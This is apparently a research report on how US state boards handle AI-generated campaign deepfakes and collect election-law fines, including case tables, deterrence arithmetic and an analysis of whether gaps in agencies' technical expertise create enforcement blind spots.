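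Legislators can't solve the problem just by adding an exemption. Montana's law had one, and Watters still found that the law likely violated the Constitution. Colorado's exemption may help its law survive a challenge, but the state also lost its first case because of it. Even with the exemption, Colorado's law still covers realistic deceptions, the fakes that most worried legislators.

### Disputes that began before the election

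On August 10, Jay Jacobs, the chair of New York's Democratic committee, complained to the State Board of Elections about Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. Blakeman had posted AI-generated videos of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as thieves, basketball players and characters from the cartoon *South Park*. *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Newsday had found at least 17 videos from the first half of 2026 and early July that appeared to contain AI-generated content. Many ended with a disclosure, but some had none.

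New York requires a disclosure on "materially deceptive media", with an exception for parody and satire, and Blakeman's campaign has called the videos clear examples of satire. Staff could find the unlabeled videos in an afternoon, but deciding whether they needed a label is harder. The campaign labeled some of the videos, which suggests that it knew about the rule. That doesn't prove the rule applied, since a cautious campaign might label a cartoon that nobody could mistake for real footage. Jacobs also objected that Blakeman was using public matching funds to pay for the videos. The board declined to comment on the complaint.

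Oregon's first test concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a primary for the congressional seat held by Janelle Bynum. One of his advertisements showed Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. In another, Bynum wore a McDonald's uniform and handed a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. After a complaint, the secretary of state's office opened an investigation in July, when the primary was already over. The investigation was still open when Axios published *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*. Lockwood could face prosecution and a fine of up to $10,000.

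Lockwood told officials that the advertisements were too outlandish for anyone to mistake for reality. That argument fails if Oregon reads its rule to require candidates to disclose any use of AI in an advertisement, but it may be a complete defense if the rule covers only realistic fakes. Officials can settle this by reading the statute and looking at the advertisements.

Washington's 2023 law relies on lawsuits by the candidates depicted, so the dispute there did not go to the state's campaign board. A political committee called WA Wins, affiliated with Republican state senators, sent voters a mailer showing Michael Shepard, a Democratic candidate for the state Senate, holding a lit match to someone's back pocket while money spilled out. On October 8, 26 days before the election, the Senate Democrats' campaign organization sent the committee a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop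 distributing the mailer and retrieve the remaining copies.

To win in court, Shepard would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. He would have to prove that the picture realistically showed something that never happened and that it gave a fundamentally different impression from the original. Democratic lawyers allege that the advertiser put an ordinary photograph of him into an invented scene. State Senator Chris Gildon, the officer listed for WA Wins, replied that "no one on Earth" believes Shepard is literally setting fire to people's trousers. Shepard could easily prove the alteration with the original photograph, but the two sides would still dispute whether the picture was realistic.

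The Washington law also leaves some people out. A group that wanted to repeal the state's new income tax posted a video showing the game show host Ken Jennings, who supports the tax, singing the Beatles' "Taxman" and pulling pension envelopes from people's hands. Jennings told Axios that nobody had asked for his consent. Since he was not a candidate, he apparently cannot sue under the law.

The Wisconsin dispute is the least well documented of these. It began with an August 4 video made with Grok Imagine, an AI image and video generator, in the congressional race between Derrick Van Orden and Rebecca Cooke. A cease-and-desist letter followed 57 days later, on September 30. News outlets that received the letter differed over how far the state's law reaches, according to *A Wisconsin Deepfake Fight Where the Only Undisputed Byline Is Grok Imagine's* (2026), a summary of press coverage from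 The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by software. The people who make campaign videos are probably unsure about the law's reach too.

### What decided each case

| Case | Enforcer | Rule | Time from complaint to outcome | Sanction | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: Kipp video | Elections Division, then a hearing officer | Label on deepfakes of candidates and officeholders | At most 112 days, ending after the election | None | Satire exemption |
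| Montana: Bartel mailers | Commissioner of Political Practices | Limits on AI-generated political messages before voting | Months; dismissal announced August 20 | None | Satire exemption, then the Constitution |
| Oregon: Lockwood advertisements | Secretary of state | Candidates must disclose AI use | Investigation opened in July and still open when Axios reported | None yet; up to $10,000 possible | Whether an absurd image needs a label |
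| New York: Blakeman videos | State Board of Elections | Label on "materially deceptive media" | Complaint filed August 10; no ruling then | None then | Satire exception |
| Washington: Shepard mailer | Courts, if the candidate sues | Ban on undisclosed synthetic media of candidates | Letter sent October 8; no lawsuit in Axios's October 22 report | None then | Whether the image is realistic |
| Wisconsin: Van Orden video | No agency involved in the letter | State law on AI in political advertising | Letter sent September 30 | None then | How far the law reaches |
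| Michigan: Nesbitt video | Elections office under the secretary of state | Label on AI-generated advertisements | No violation apparent, since the video carried a disclosure | None | Compliance |
| California: Kohls parody | Anyone entitled to sue the poster | Limits on deceptive election content, with labels on satire | Kohls sued in September 2024; the judge struck down the law in August 2025 | None | The Constitution |

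Lack of technical expertise did not decide any of the cases that have ended. The Colorado label disclosed the use of AI, Montana's commissioner needed only to look at the mailers, and Kohls's video was openly a parody. New York and Oregon can also decide most of what is in dispute without forensic work. Of the open disputes, the one over the Washington mailer is the most likely to need some technical evidence, but its main question is how a voter would understand the picture.

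Delay was a more serious obstacle, but it came from ordinary procedure. Colorado moved quickly until the hearing, and Montana let simple complaints sit. An expert in image forensics would not have sped up either case much. A lawyer who knew the First Amendment well and read each complaint as it arrived might have, and might also have warned Colorado's division that its case was weak before the division spent two months on it.

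These cases overrepresent obvious fakes, however, because people complain about the fakes they notice, such as a picture of a candidate with glowing red eyes. A realistic recording of something a candidate never said would be harder to spot, and its maker would be more likely to deny using AI. The boards have not yet had to prove that kind of case in any of the disputes described here. Their record so far mostly covers exaggerated advertisements, for which the law gives the maker a good defense.

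### When the advertiser uses the label

In the 2026 campaign, Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan who later dropped out, complied with the state's AI disclosure law by making the disclosure part of an attack ad. His June video showed him driving a tractor toward Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. At the end, an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, told viewers that Michigan law required the disclosure and that AI had generated the whole video.

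The ad shocked some viewers, but as Hermani describes it, the disclosure was plain and covered the whole video. A labeling law could do nothing more for Whitmer. In *AI regulations do little to change what people see*, Jackson (2026) raises the same problem about Michigan and other states, where regulation may make little difference to what reaches voters. A bigger enforcement staff would not fix this, because the limit is in the rule itself. Legislators who want to stop such videos would have to ban them, and a ban on a labeled political caricature would be very hard to defend under the reasoning in *Kohls*.

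Labels seem to affect how voters respond. Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed Adam Silver, chair of California's FPPC. Silver said the commission had consulted campaign consultants, their lawyers and good government groups about the state's label rule, which he expects to be "straightforward to apply". He also pointed to research by the American Association of Political Consultants. According to Greenwood, it found that viewers trusted an otherwise identical advertisement less when it ended with an AI disclaimer. The association's members have a commercial reason to dislike labels, though the finding is plausible.

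Silver concluded that the disclaimer becomes "an intermediary" between the campaign and the voter, so a regulator that applies the rule affects speech. If so, campaigns have a reason to leave the label off, and their lawyers have a better argument that the requirement burdens speech. California's commission could face both problems in a single case if an advertiser omits the label on purpose and then challenges the rule in court.

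## Setting fines and collecting them

None of the finished disputes over AI campaign advertisements ended in a fine, so the evidence on penalties has to come from the boards' ordinary cases. Boards usually set fines themselves, but many have little power to collect them.

### How boards decide the amount

The simplest method is to charge a fixed sum for each late report, typically $500 in Texas. Rhode Island charges $25 plus $2 a day until the report arrives, according to Ocean State Media's *R.I. elections board slashes campaign finance fines*. Nobody has to judge how serious the violation was, so a clerk or a computer can apply either rule.

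Small daily fines can grow into very large debts. A Rhode Island candidate who never closes a campaign account owes a new report every quarter, and each missing report brings a $25 fine plus $2 a day. After 90 missed quarters, the reports are about 4,100 days late on average, and the fines total 90 × ($25 + $2 × 4,100), or about $740,000. Former state senator Patrick McDonald, who missed 90 reports, owed $737,900. According to What's Up Newp (2026), judges have regularly cut such fines as excessive when debtors went to court.

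Georgia's legislature set an even steeper scale of late fines for lobbyists. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Another fine mess for the Georgia ethics commission* (2016) reported that a lobbyist owed $275 for a report a few days late, another $1,000 after a week and another $10,000 after three weeks. Most lobbyists had no spending to report. One retired court administrator faced $134,800 in fines for failing to file lobbying reports in the eight months after she left her job. Legislators did not apply this scale to candidates.

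Boards can also negotiate. The California Fair Political Practices Commission settles most cases for far less than its maximum of $5,000 per violation. In August 2026 its staff proposed a fine of $480, about 2 percent of the maximum, for a school board candidate's committee with two late reports and two missing advertising disclosures. Another education board candidate agreed to pay $2,200 for a single late report. The commission places small cases in penalty tiers, and the second candidate's case was in a higher tier.

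Georgia negotiated a much larger fine with the New Georgia Project and its affiliated action fund, which had failed to register as a campaign committee before the 2018 election. The groups admitted 16 violations and agreed to pay $300,000, a state record, according to Michigan Public (2025). The fine came more than six years after the vote and equaled about 9 percent of the $3.2 million the groups had spent supporting Stacey Abrams and other candidates.

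Colorado wrote a similar percentage into its deepfake law. Plural Policy's *Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures* (2024) reports that a hearing officer may impose at least 10 percent of the amount spent to advertise an improperly labeled deepfake, or at least $100 per violation when nobody paid for advertising. A percentage keeps the fine from being trivial for a rich campaign, but it depends on spending rather than reach. A campaign could post an AI-made video on its own account and face a minimum of $100 even if supporters shared it a million times. Louisiana's fine for undisclosed cloned-voice calls does not depend on what the caller spent.

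### What happened to unpaid fines in Texas

The Texas Tribune (2024) counted 2,500 unpaid fines that the Texas Ethics Commission had referred to the attorney general's office since Ken Paxton became attorney general in 2015. The office had filed 175 lawsuits over them, equal to 7 percent of the fines. A single suit can cover several fines, so the share that reached court may be somewhat higher. About three quarters of the suits date from before 2020. The office filed none in 2020 or 2021, 18 in 2022, 25 in 2023 and one in the first half of 2024.

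In 2019, 327 filers owed $1.3 million. By June 2024, 750 filers owed $3.6 million. The average debt rose only from about $4,000 to $4,800, so most of the increase in the total came from more filers owing money.

Paxton was one of them, owing $11,300 for three late reports. He paid it from a $2.4 million campaign account on June 25, 2024, 13 days after the Tribune first asked his office how it pursued debtors. He had also refused to represent the commission in lawsuits brought by Empower Texans, a political committee that had given his campaign hundreds of thousands of dollars. The commission won, but spent $1.1 million on outside lawyers.

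In September 2025 the attorney general's office raised its thresholds for collecting fines. It had accepted referrals of late-filing fines of $1,000 or more and sued over those of $2,500 or more. According to the Texas Ethics Commission, it no longer tries to collect late-filing fines under $15,000 or fines from sworn complaints under $5,000. The office immediately sent back nearly 240 referrals. Paxton's old debt would now be too small to pursue. At $500 a report, a filer would have to miss 30 deadlines to reach the late-filing threshold.

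Some threshold for suing makes sense, because a lawsuit over $500 costs more than it recovers. But once filers know the figure, they can plan around it, and the commission reports that people who owe more than the threshold now complain that the state is singling them out. The commission could hire a collection firm if the attorney general approved, but the firm could only send more letters. The legislature let the 2025 reform bill die and has not given the commission the power to file its own collection suits.

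The commission recovered $460,967 in penalties in fiscal 2025, which ended just before the thresholds rose. Calculating a collection rate would require the total imposed over the same period. With so few lawsuits, most of the money probably came from people who paid without being sued. The higher thresholds are unlikely to affect them much, but they remove the main threat against people who would not pay otherwise. Because a Texas deepfake case would normally begin with a sworn complaint, the state would not pursue an unpaid fine of less than $5,000 under the new thresholds.

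### Unpaid fines in other states

The totals below come from different years and cover different kinds of fines, so they do not rank the states.

| Body | Unpaid fines | Date of figure | Main reason for the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Ethics Commission | $3.6 million | June 2024 | Attorney general rarely sues |
| Rhode Island Board of Elections | $6.2 million | October 2025 | Daily charges on very old reports |
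| Georgia's ethics commission | $7.7 million | January 2016 | Steep automatic fines on lobbyists, thousands of small debts |
| South Carolina State Ethics Commission | $2.3 million | June 2026 | Many $100 debts and some very large ones |
| Iowa Ethics and Campaign Disclosure Board | About $9,040 | June 2022 | One notice and no follow-up |
| California secretary of state | $2 million | April 2021 | Three letters and no further action |
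| California FPPC | $414,112 | April 2021, for cases from 2014 to 2020 | Remainder after most violators paid |

Iowa's collection problem was the easiest to fix. Kauffman (2024) reports in *Auditor* that the board mailed violators a notice without a deadline or payment instructions, then made no attempt to collect. After the audit period, it added a 30-day deadline, payment instructions and automatic second and third notices. The board still cannot force anyone to pay, because legislators did not pass the bills it wanted in 2023 and 2024.

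In Rhode Island, total debt grew from nearly $5.1 million in September 2021 to $6.2 million in October 2025, and more than 99 percent of it was over 120 days old. The board then began cutting old debts to amounts people might pay and referring them to state collectors, who can garnish wages and place liens on property. It reduced the first nine debts from a combined total of nearly $2.2 million to $90,612. By January 2026 it had reduced 26 debts, and only two people had paid in full, although the latest group still had most of its 90 days left to pay. Forgiving old debt raises the collection rate even when no money comes in. A fine of a few thousand dollars is also easier to defend in court than one of $700,000.

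Georgia has long carried large balances of unpaid fines and written off part of them. In 2011 the state's commission cut late fines to less than $1 million when they should have totaled $5 million to $7 million, partly because of the cost of mailing notices, according to the Associated Press (2011), in *Newspaper*. By January 2016 it had 7,329 unpaid fines. The median was $125, but a few lobbyists owed so much that the average was about $1,050.

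More recent Georgia figures come from one county, where 16 officials owed at least $7,125 for more than 50 late or missing reports (Corley, 2025, *Macon elected officials owe thousands to Georgia Ethics Commission*). The state also collects small sums by agreement. After a routine audit of legislators' filings in 2025, one state senator agreed to pay $500 for a missing campaign report and two years of missing financial disclosures (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025, *State senators admit to campaign finance violations*). Local candidates will begin filing directly with the state in 2027, which will probably lead to many more debts of this size.

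South Carolina publishes better figures than most states. The State Ethics Commission's *Debtors List* (2026) showed $2,310,414.73 owed on June 17, including $210,805.95 owed by one school board candidate. An earlier investigation, The Sumter Item's *South Carolina politicians blow off their ethics fines with few consequences*, counted nearly $2.9 million owed by 370 people. The commission collected $399,652 in fiscal 2024, $419,773 in 2025 and $401,451 in 2026. At that pace it would need almost six years to clear the list, even with no new fines.

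The commission keeps the money it collects, so it has an incentive to pursue payment. South Carolina State Ethics Commission's *Fines and Fees Report* shows that the state revenue department's debt programs brought in about a third of the total collected in fiscal 2026. But collections rose only 5 percent in fiscal 2025, while new cases against late and missing filers rose 23 percent, from 1,516 to 1,867. South Carolina State Ethics Commission's *2025 Annual Accountability Report* (2025) lists the increase in cases as an 18.8 percent decrease, apparently because someone compared the two years in the wrong order.

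California's secretary of state fines late filers separately from the FPPC. The office had collected more than $3.6 million in the previous six years, but CalMatters found in 2021 that it sent each debtor three letters and then stopped. Its list of debtors, which included 26 state lawmakers and 21 judges, was unreliable. One senator paid $1,120 and then learned that the office had fined him by mistake. Others had already settled the same late reports with the FPPC. An agency needs to be sure that people owe the fines before it tries harder to collect them.

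### Debtors who cannot pay and debtors who do not

Much of what the largest debtors owe is probably uncollectible. Almost none of Rhode Island's six-figure debtors ever answered the board, and many had moved away or changed phone numbers. McDonald, who owed the most, had served a prison sentence for embezzling from his law clients.

Political committees can also run out of money or close before paying their fines. Mississippi Conservatives, a federal political committee, spent about $3.3 million in 2014 to help a senator win a primary. In October 2016 it agreed to a $19,000 fine, less than 1 percent of that spending. The following June it had less than $1,500 in cash and still hadn't paid, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2017). Another committee, Warriors for Liberty, agreed to pay $7,150 but didn't, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign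 finance law, then approved its request to close. Candidates are usually not personally liable for a federal committee's fines.

Texas closes part of this gap by making a political committee's treasurer responsible for its fines, according to the Texas Ethics Commission's *Delinquent Filers & Unpaid Penalties*. The problem is still likely to be common with AI advertisements, because a committee formed for one election can spend all its money on a deceptive video in October and have none left when a board rules the next year.

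Other debtors have money. Texas state representative Ron Reynolds owed $77,013 in 2024 and had nearly $64,000 in his campaign account. The ethics commission had referred him to the attorney general 20 times, the state had sued him six times, and voters had re-elected him five times. A sitting Rhode Island legislator owed $216 while holding $88,315 in campaign funds, according to an earlier What's Up Newp report. A South Carolina lawmaker promised during his 2018 campaign to deal with $10,000 in fines but never did, according to The Voice of Blythewood and Fairfield's *SC politicians blow off their ethics fines with few consequences*.

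Debts like these are a better test of how well a board collects fines than the total it is owed, because the money exists and the board knows where to find the person. A few states use ballot access to get candidates to pay. The Tribune reports that Missouri and Illinois bar candidates who have not paid their fines. A South Carolina bill introduced for the 2025-26 session would also bar them unless they are on a payment plan, and would reduce old balances above $5,000 to $5,000, according to Plural Policy's *Ethics Fines* (2024).

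### Boards that collect most of their fines

California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) seems to collect nearly all the fines it imposes. In 2021, $414,112 was still unpaid from cases dating from 2014 through 2020. The commission imposed about $2.74 million in 2019 and 2020 alone, so unpaid fines were at most about 15 percent of the total imposed over the seven years, and probably less, since the earlier five years would add to that total.

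Newer figures are consistent with this. The FPPC imposed $543,539 in fines in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it collected $485,838 from settlements and $13,421 from older debts, together equal to 92 percent of the 2025 total. The two periods overlap by only six months, so this is only a rough check on the collection rate.

Settlement explains much of this. The California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC)'s *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 93 settlements and only three defaults, cases where the accused never responded. Someone who has negotiated a fine is more likely to pay it than someone who gets a bill in the mail. If a fine goes unpaid, the FPPC can ask the state tax agency to take the money from tax refunds and lottery winnings.

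The FEC had also collected the vast majority of its fines when the Center for Public Integrity examined its record in 2017. It had been imposing about $997,000 in fines a year, and about $1.3 million had gone unpaid since 2000. If it imposed fines at a similar rate throughout that period, about 8 percent of the total went unpaid. Most debtors who avoided paying did so by waiting. After 180 days the FEC passed the debt to the Treasury, which sent letters, sometimes hired a collection agency, and often returned the debt as uncollectable. The Treasury had never referred an FEC debt to the Justice Department for a lawsuit.

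### What a violator can expect to pay

Economists estimate how much a penalty deters by multiplying four numbers:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × collection rate × fine

Texas's filing system detects nearly every late candidate report and the commission fines automatically, so the probabilities of detection and of a fine are both close to 1. If three quarters of these $500 fines were eventually paid, the expected cost of filing late would be about 1 × 1 × 0.75 × $500, or $375.

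But an average collection rate combines people who pay when they get the bill with people who have decided not to. For the second group, the expected cost of a fine depends on the chance that the state will force payment. If that chance is roughly the Tribune's 7 percent, the expected cost falls to $35. Since September 2025, it has been close to zero for debts under $15,000.

Even a fine that is always paid can be too small to deter violations. In 2024 Texas state representative Shawn Thierry filed a campaign report 56 days late, after losing a primary runoff in which opponents had accused her of relying on Republican donors. The report showed that more than half of the $200,000 she had raised came from donors who traditionally support Republicans. Thierry blamed the delay on a death in an aide's family. She faced a $500 fine, the same amount a candidate would have faced for withholding the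 report on purpose.

California's weak point is instead that it fines few of the violators it catches. Its staff found violations in 878 of the cases they closed in 2025 but imposed a fine in only about one in nine of them. If the FPPC collects 90 percent of the $543,539 in fines, that averages about $560 per case with a violation. A high collection rate does little to deter people when most violations end in a warning.

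An unlabeled AI advertisement in Colorado is harder to estimate, because the state has hardly any record of enforcing its law. Suppose that enforcers detect half of the unlabeled advertisements, penalize a quarter of those and collect 90 percent of the fines. The three numbers multiply to 0.1125. With the minimum fines, the results are:

| Spending on the advertisement | Minimum fine | Expected cost under these assumptions |
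|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $11.25 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $56.25 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $562.50 |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,625 |

The assumptions are guesses, and probably generous. The first complaint decided under the law ended without a penalty, and a realistic fake would be harder to detect than a video of a senator at a supermarket checkout. Even if every step always succeeded, the minimum fine would add only 10 percent to the cost of a paid advertisement.

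Whether that deters anyone depends on what an advertiser gains by leaving off the label. Viewers seem to trust labeled advertisements less. Suppose omitting the label makes a $50,000 advertisement worth 5 percent more to a campaign, or $2,500. The campaign comes out about $1,940 ahead after the expected fine. The fine would have to be $2,500 ÷ 0.1125, or about $22,200 (44 percent of the spending), to cancel the gain. Present law permits a fine that large because a hearing officer may go above the minimum.

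The formula also shows which change would help most in each state. If Colorado already collected 90 percent of its fines, collecting more would gain it little, but doubling the chance of a sanction would double the expected cost of a violation. In Texas, where late filers are certain to be caught, a credible threat of collection would make the most difference.

### Costs the formula leaves out

In Colorado, a candidate shown in an unlabeled deepfake can also sue for compensatory and punitive damages and ask for attorney's fees. A lawsuit could cost the advertiser far more than 10 percent of its spending, but the candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the advertiser acted knowingly or recklessly. Defending a case is expensive even for an advertiser that wins.

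Publicity sometimes gets people to pay when letters fail. Paxton paid after reporters called. The television host Joe Scarborough's old congressional committee had owed the FEC $80.56 for more than 14 years, and he paid on the day the Center for Public Integrity asked him about it. Texas posts the names of people with unpaid late-filing penalties and removes them after they pay. Governor Gavin Newsom's $31,500 settlement was small for a politician of his prominence, but it led the California Globe to list the companies behind the payments he had reported late, including $200,000 from Amazon.

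Publicity has limits, as Reynolds's re-elections show. It could even help the maker of an AI advertisement, since a complaint puts the video back in the news. The person who broke the rule may also pay little of the fine personally. Paxton paid with campaign money, and Texas lets political committees use their funds for fines.

Most people obey filing rules even when the expected fine is tiny. Of 23,780 California officials who owed a statement of economic interests for 2025, 89 percent filed on time and only 2 percent had not filed by early August 2026. In Rhode Island, the share of candidates who filed late or not at all fell from 20–25 percent to less than 10 percent over five or six years. The elections board attributed its success with current filers to contacting them before each deadline and sending two notices to those who missed it. A board could remind every registered committee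 about AI labels in the same way, though a reminder would not reach an anonymous account or persuade an advertiser who left the label off on purpose.

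## Whether gaps in expertise create predictable blind spots

A violator's expected penalty depends first on the chance of being caught. That chance is nearly certain for a late candidate report in Texas and probably close to zero for a New York employer that hides its hiring software. A common explanation for missed violations is that agencies lack technical staff. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) advises state enforcers that technologists' knowledge is "essential for modern enforcement". That may well be right, but agencies also miss violations for reasons that technologists could not fix.

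### A claim that can fail

The claim is that agencies without technical staff repeatedly miss the same kinds of violation, and that an observer can predict which kinds. A blind spot is a kind of violation that an agency's ordinary procedures systematically miss. An overworked agency that drops half its cases at random does not have a blind spot in this sense, because it is no more likely to miss one kind of violation than another.

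The claim that gaps in expertise create predictable blind spots would be wrong if agencies missed simple and complicated violations at similar rates. Even if they missed complicated violations more often, a lack of expertise would not be the cause if an agency hired technical staff, kept the same budget and powers, and still missed the same kinds of violations.

One can predict these blind spots by asking whether a violation is evident from a document alone, whether an outsider would notice it and complain, and whether only the accused has the data needed to prove it.

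| Violation | Shows on a document? | Would an outsider notice and complain? | Does only the accused hold the proof? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late campaign report | Yes, as a date | No complaint needed, since the agency knows the deadline | No | Nearly always caught |
| Unlabeled AI advertisement | The missing label shows, but the use of AI may not | Usually if the fake is obvious, often not if it is realistic | Partly | Obvious fakes caught, realistic ones missed |
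| Unposted bias audit | The gap on the website shows, but not whether the law applies | Rarely | Yes, records of how managers use the tool | Mostly missed |
| Wrong bias audit | Some errors show to a trained reader, but missing applicants do not | Rarely, apart from researchers | Yes, applicant records | Mostly missed |
| Undisclosed use of a hiring tool | No | Almost never | Yes, shared at most with the vendor | Nearly always missed |
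| False safety document | No | Mainly employees | Yes, test logs and messages | Missed unless an insider reports it |

These questions are only partly about an agency's skills. Whether outsiders notice a violation depends on what they can see, and an agency's access to private data depends mostly on its legal powers. Technical staff help an agency read the documents it already has and know what to demand. The faulty bias audit should therefore be the best test of expertise, because the agency can start from a published document.

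There is suggestive evidence that gaps in expertise create predictable blind spots. State auditors found far more possible violations in companies' bias audits than New York City's consumer agency did. But the agency had not asked the city's technology office for help, so its procedure was partly at fault.

### What California's agency actually penalizes

California publishes the best figures on kinds of violation. Only about 2 percent of the cases in which its campaign agency found violations in 2025 ended in a penalty on the track for serious cases. The California Fair Political Practices Commission also sorted most of the cases it closed in April and May 2026 by subject:

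| Subject | Ended with a warning letter or an educational course | Closed without action |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' financial disclosures | 36 | 5 |
| Campaign reports and other campaign rules | 16 | 3 |
| Advertisements | 4 | 1 |
| Gifts | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicts of interest | 0 | 1 |
| Pay-to-play (officials deciding matters that involve their donors) | 0 | 2 |

Another 22 cases from those months ended in settlements, which the agency did not include in that breakdown. The 12 small settlements that staff presented in June 2026 show a similar mix. Nine were for late filing or reporting, two for missing advertising disclosures and one for missing records. The 12 penalties totaled $18,020.

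This pattern fits the table of predictions, since most sanctions were for violations that show up as a missing or late document. It is weak evidence of a blind spot, though, because late filing may simply be the most common violation. Suppose that officials and committees commit 900 filing violations and 100 hidden ones, such as disguised contributions. An agency that catches 95 percent of the filing violations and 10 percent of the hidden ones will sanction 855 and 10. If there were only 11 hidden violations, an agency that caught 95 percent of both kinds would report almost the same totals, so readers could not tell from published statistics which agency had the blind spot.

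Thorough audits of randomly chosen committees would show how common hidden violations are. California adopted only eight audit reports in 2025, covering candidates and committees that had received a total of $516,695, according to the FPPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

The same report describes 11 major cases, with file numbers that appear to begin with the year the agency opened each case. Four cases, opened between 2021 and 2024, concerned mailings or newsletters that local governments had illegally sent to residents at public expense. Four others, opened between 2018 and 2020, concerned money that somebody had concealed or misused: $320,000 in contributions made in another company's name, contributions that a state Senate candidate routed through family members, campaign funds spent on personal purposes, and personal loans to a mayor with no written agreement. Hidden payments seem to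 take investigators years longer to prove than illegal mailings, which give residents the evidence directly. Eleven cases chosen by the agency are too few to measure the difference.

These cases also show that an agency can punish violations that score badly on all three questions. The Senate candidate's violation was found in an audit by the state tax agency's political audit program, and a rival candidate would have had little chance of discovering it. Disguised contributions resemble false safety documents in that the paperwork looks complete and the truth is in private records. California has staff who can trace money through bank records, and they sometimes find violations that others cannot see. But the auditors also had a legal right to those records, so the case shows the value of access as much as the value of skill.

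Nearly all of the first complaints about AI advertisements concerned obvious exaggerations, which fits the prediction for unlabeled advertisements. The explanation fits less well, because Colorado lost its case on the question of satire, not for lack of evidence.

### Technical skills in state government

Recent surveys of technical skills cover whole state governments, and most focus on governments' own use of AI. NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) covered 51 chief information officers, who run states' and territories' computer systems. In 82 percent of their offices, employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Seventy-one percent reported that their state was training employees in it, but only 25 percent had money set aside for it. In January 2026 NASCIO (2026), the officers' national association, still listed a skills gap among the states'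 main difficulties with the technology.

A Hoover Institution survey of more than 1,000 civil servants found that one in four used generative AI at work, while safeguards and training lagged. Learning to draft memos with a chatbot also does little to prepare employees to check a company's test logs.

Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) rated how ready each state and Washington, D.C., was to use AI. It put 8 in the lowest category, 17 in the next, 15 in the third and 11 in the highest. It also noted that states often set up governance bodies before they had much technical expertise. Texas and Colorado are both in the top category, but the Texas Ethics Commission has no one whose job is to examine digital evidence, so a state's rating is a poor guide to its boards' expertise.

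Difficulty recruiting may not be the main obstacle to gaining technical expertise. Young (2026) surveyed 606 personnel managers, most of them in local government, for *State and Local Government Workforce Survey Report 2026*. Only 35 percent had trouble filling information technology posts, compared with 66 percent for engineers and 58 percent for police. Recruiting became easier over three years, but the share reporting hiring freezes rose from 2 percent to 18 percent in the same period. Machine learning specialists are presumably harder to hire than network administrators, but a hiring freeze would prevent a board from hiring either.

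Young also asked personnel offices about the rules for their own use of AI, and 16 percent required tests for bias. The low figure is less worrying because few of these offices used AI to choose among applicants. Still, it suggests that most public employers have little practice with the kind of test that New York City requires of private employers.

Cybersecurity shows how hard it is to separate the effects of skills gaps from those of underfunding. The share of state security chiefs who were very or extremely confident that they could protect public data fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2026 (Deloitte and NASCIO 2026). The chiefs reported both funding shortfalls and skills gaps.

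California's FPPC has at least begun to look into AI. In 2025 it held a public panel on detecting AI in campaign advertising, and it has started developing AI tools for its own work.

### Explanations other than expertise

A lack of money is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out because agencies buy expertise with money. But an agency that lacks only technical skill should handle a complicated bribery or money-laundering case well and fail on AI cases, while one that lacks money should neglect any case that takes many hours, technical or not. California's slow cases about hidden payments involved no AI, which favors a shortage of money and time as the explanation.

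Some failures are due entirely to missing legal powers. Texas staff already know about the blank contractor forms and the committees that spend donations on their own organizers, but have no authority to act on either. A technologist would only find more violations that the commission cannot punish.

Political control may be why agencies lack money and powers. *Understanding the Limited Authority of Ethics Commissions* points out that legislators and governors create ethics commissions to oversee themselves, so they have a reason to keep the commissions from becoming too successful. One way is to appoint commissioners with strong ties to the political establishment. A legislature that wanted a weak commission could also deprive it of technologists, so a shortage of expertise may be a result of political control rather than a separate cause of weakness.

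In *Predicting Political Influence on State Ethics Commissions* (Rauh 2015), respondents were more likely to consider a commission free from political interference if it had more money and more staff, and money had the stronger association, according to Rauh's summary, *Depending on how they are appointed State Ethics Commissions can be vulnerable*. These responses are opinions and don't show whether better-funded commissions find more violations. Independence could also lead to better funding, since politicians who leave a commission alone may be the ones who fund it properly.

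Confidentiality rules make blind spots harder to measure. Texas law keeps most complaint outcomes secret, so an outsider who sees no penalty for a deceptive advertisement can't tell whether the commission missed it, dismissed it or is still investigating it. Some apparent blind spots may be cases the commission examined and dropped for good reasons.

Free-speech limits produce failures that, from outside, look like those caused by gaps in expertise, as Montana's dropped complaints did. Better detection might help in a case about a realistic fake, because judges are more willing to accept rules against deliberate deception. The agency would still need a law that survives a court challenge.

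### Do ethics commissions reduce corruption?

Adding technologists to commissions would be less promising if commissions as a whole had no effect. Crider and Milyo (2013), in *Do State Ethics Commissions Reduce Political Corruption?*, used the fact that states created their commissions at different times. Twenty-eight states had one by 1980 and 41 by 2010. They measured corruption by federal convictions of state and local officials from 1986 to 2010, which averaged 0.13 a year per 10,000 government employees.

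States with commissions had more convictions than states without them. That comparison is misleading if scandals cause states to create commissions, so Crider and Milyo used three approaches:

1. They compared conviction rates, and the change in those rates from the 1990s to the 2000s, with the age of each state's commission.
2. They used regression to relate each state's institutions in one five-year period to its convictions in the next, allowing for differences in income, education, party control and other factors.
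3. They followed convictions through the five years before and after each state created its commission.

None of these showed that commissions reduce corruption. In the five-year comparison, having a commission was associated with 0.02 more convictions per 10,000 employees, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Requiring a balance of parties among the commissioners made no clear difference. Convictions rose noticeably, by about 0.12, only in the year a state created its commission, which suggests that states tend to act after a scandal.

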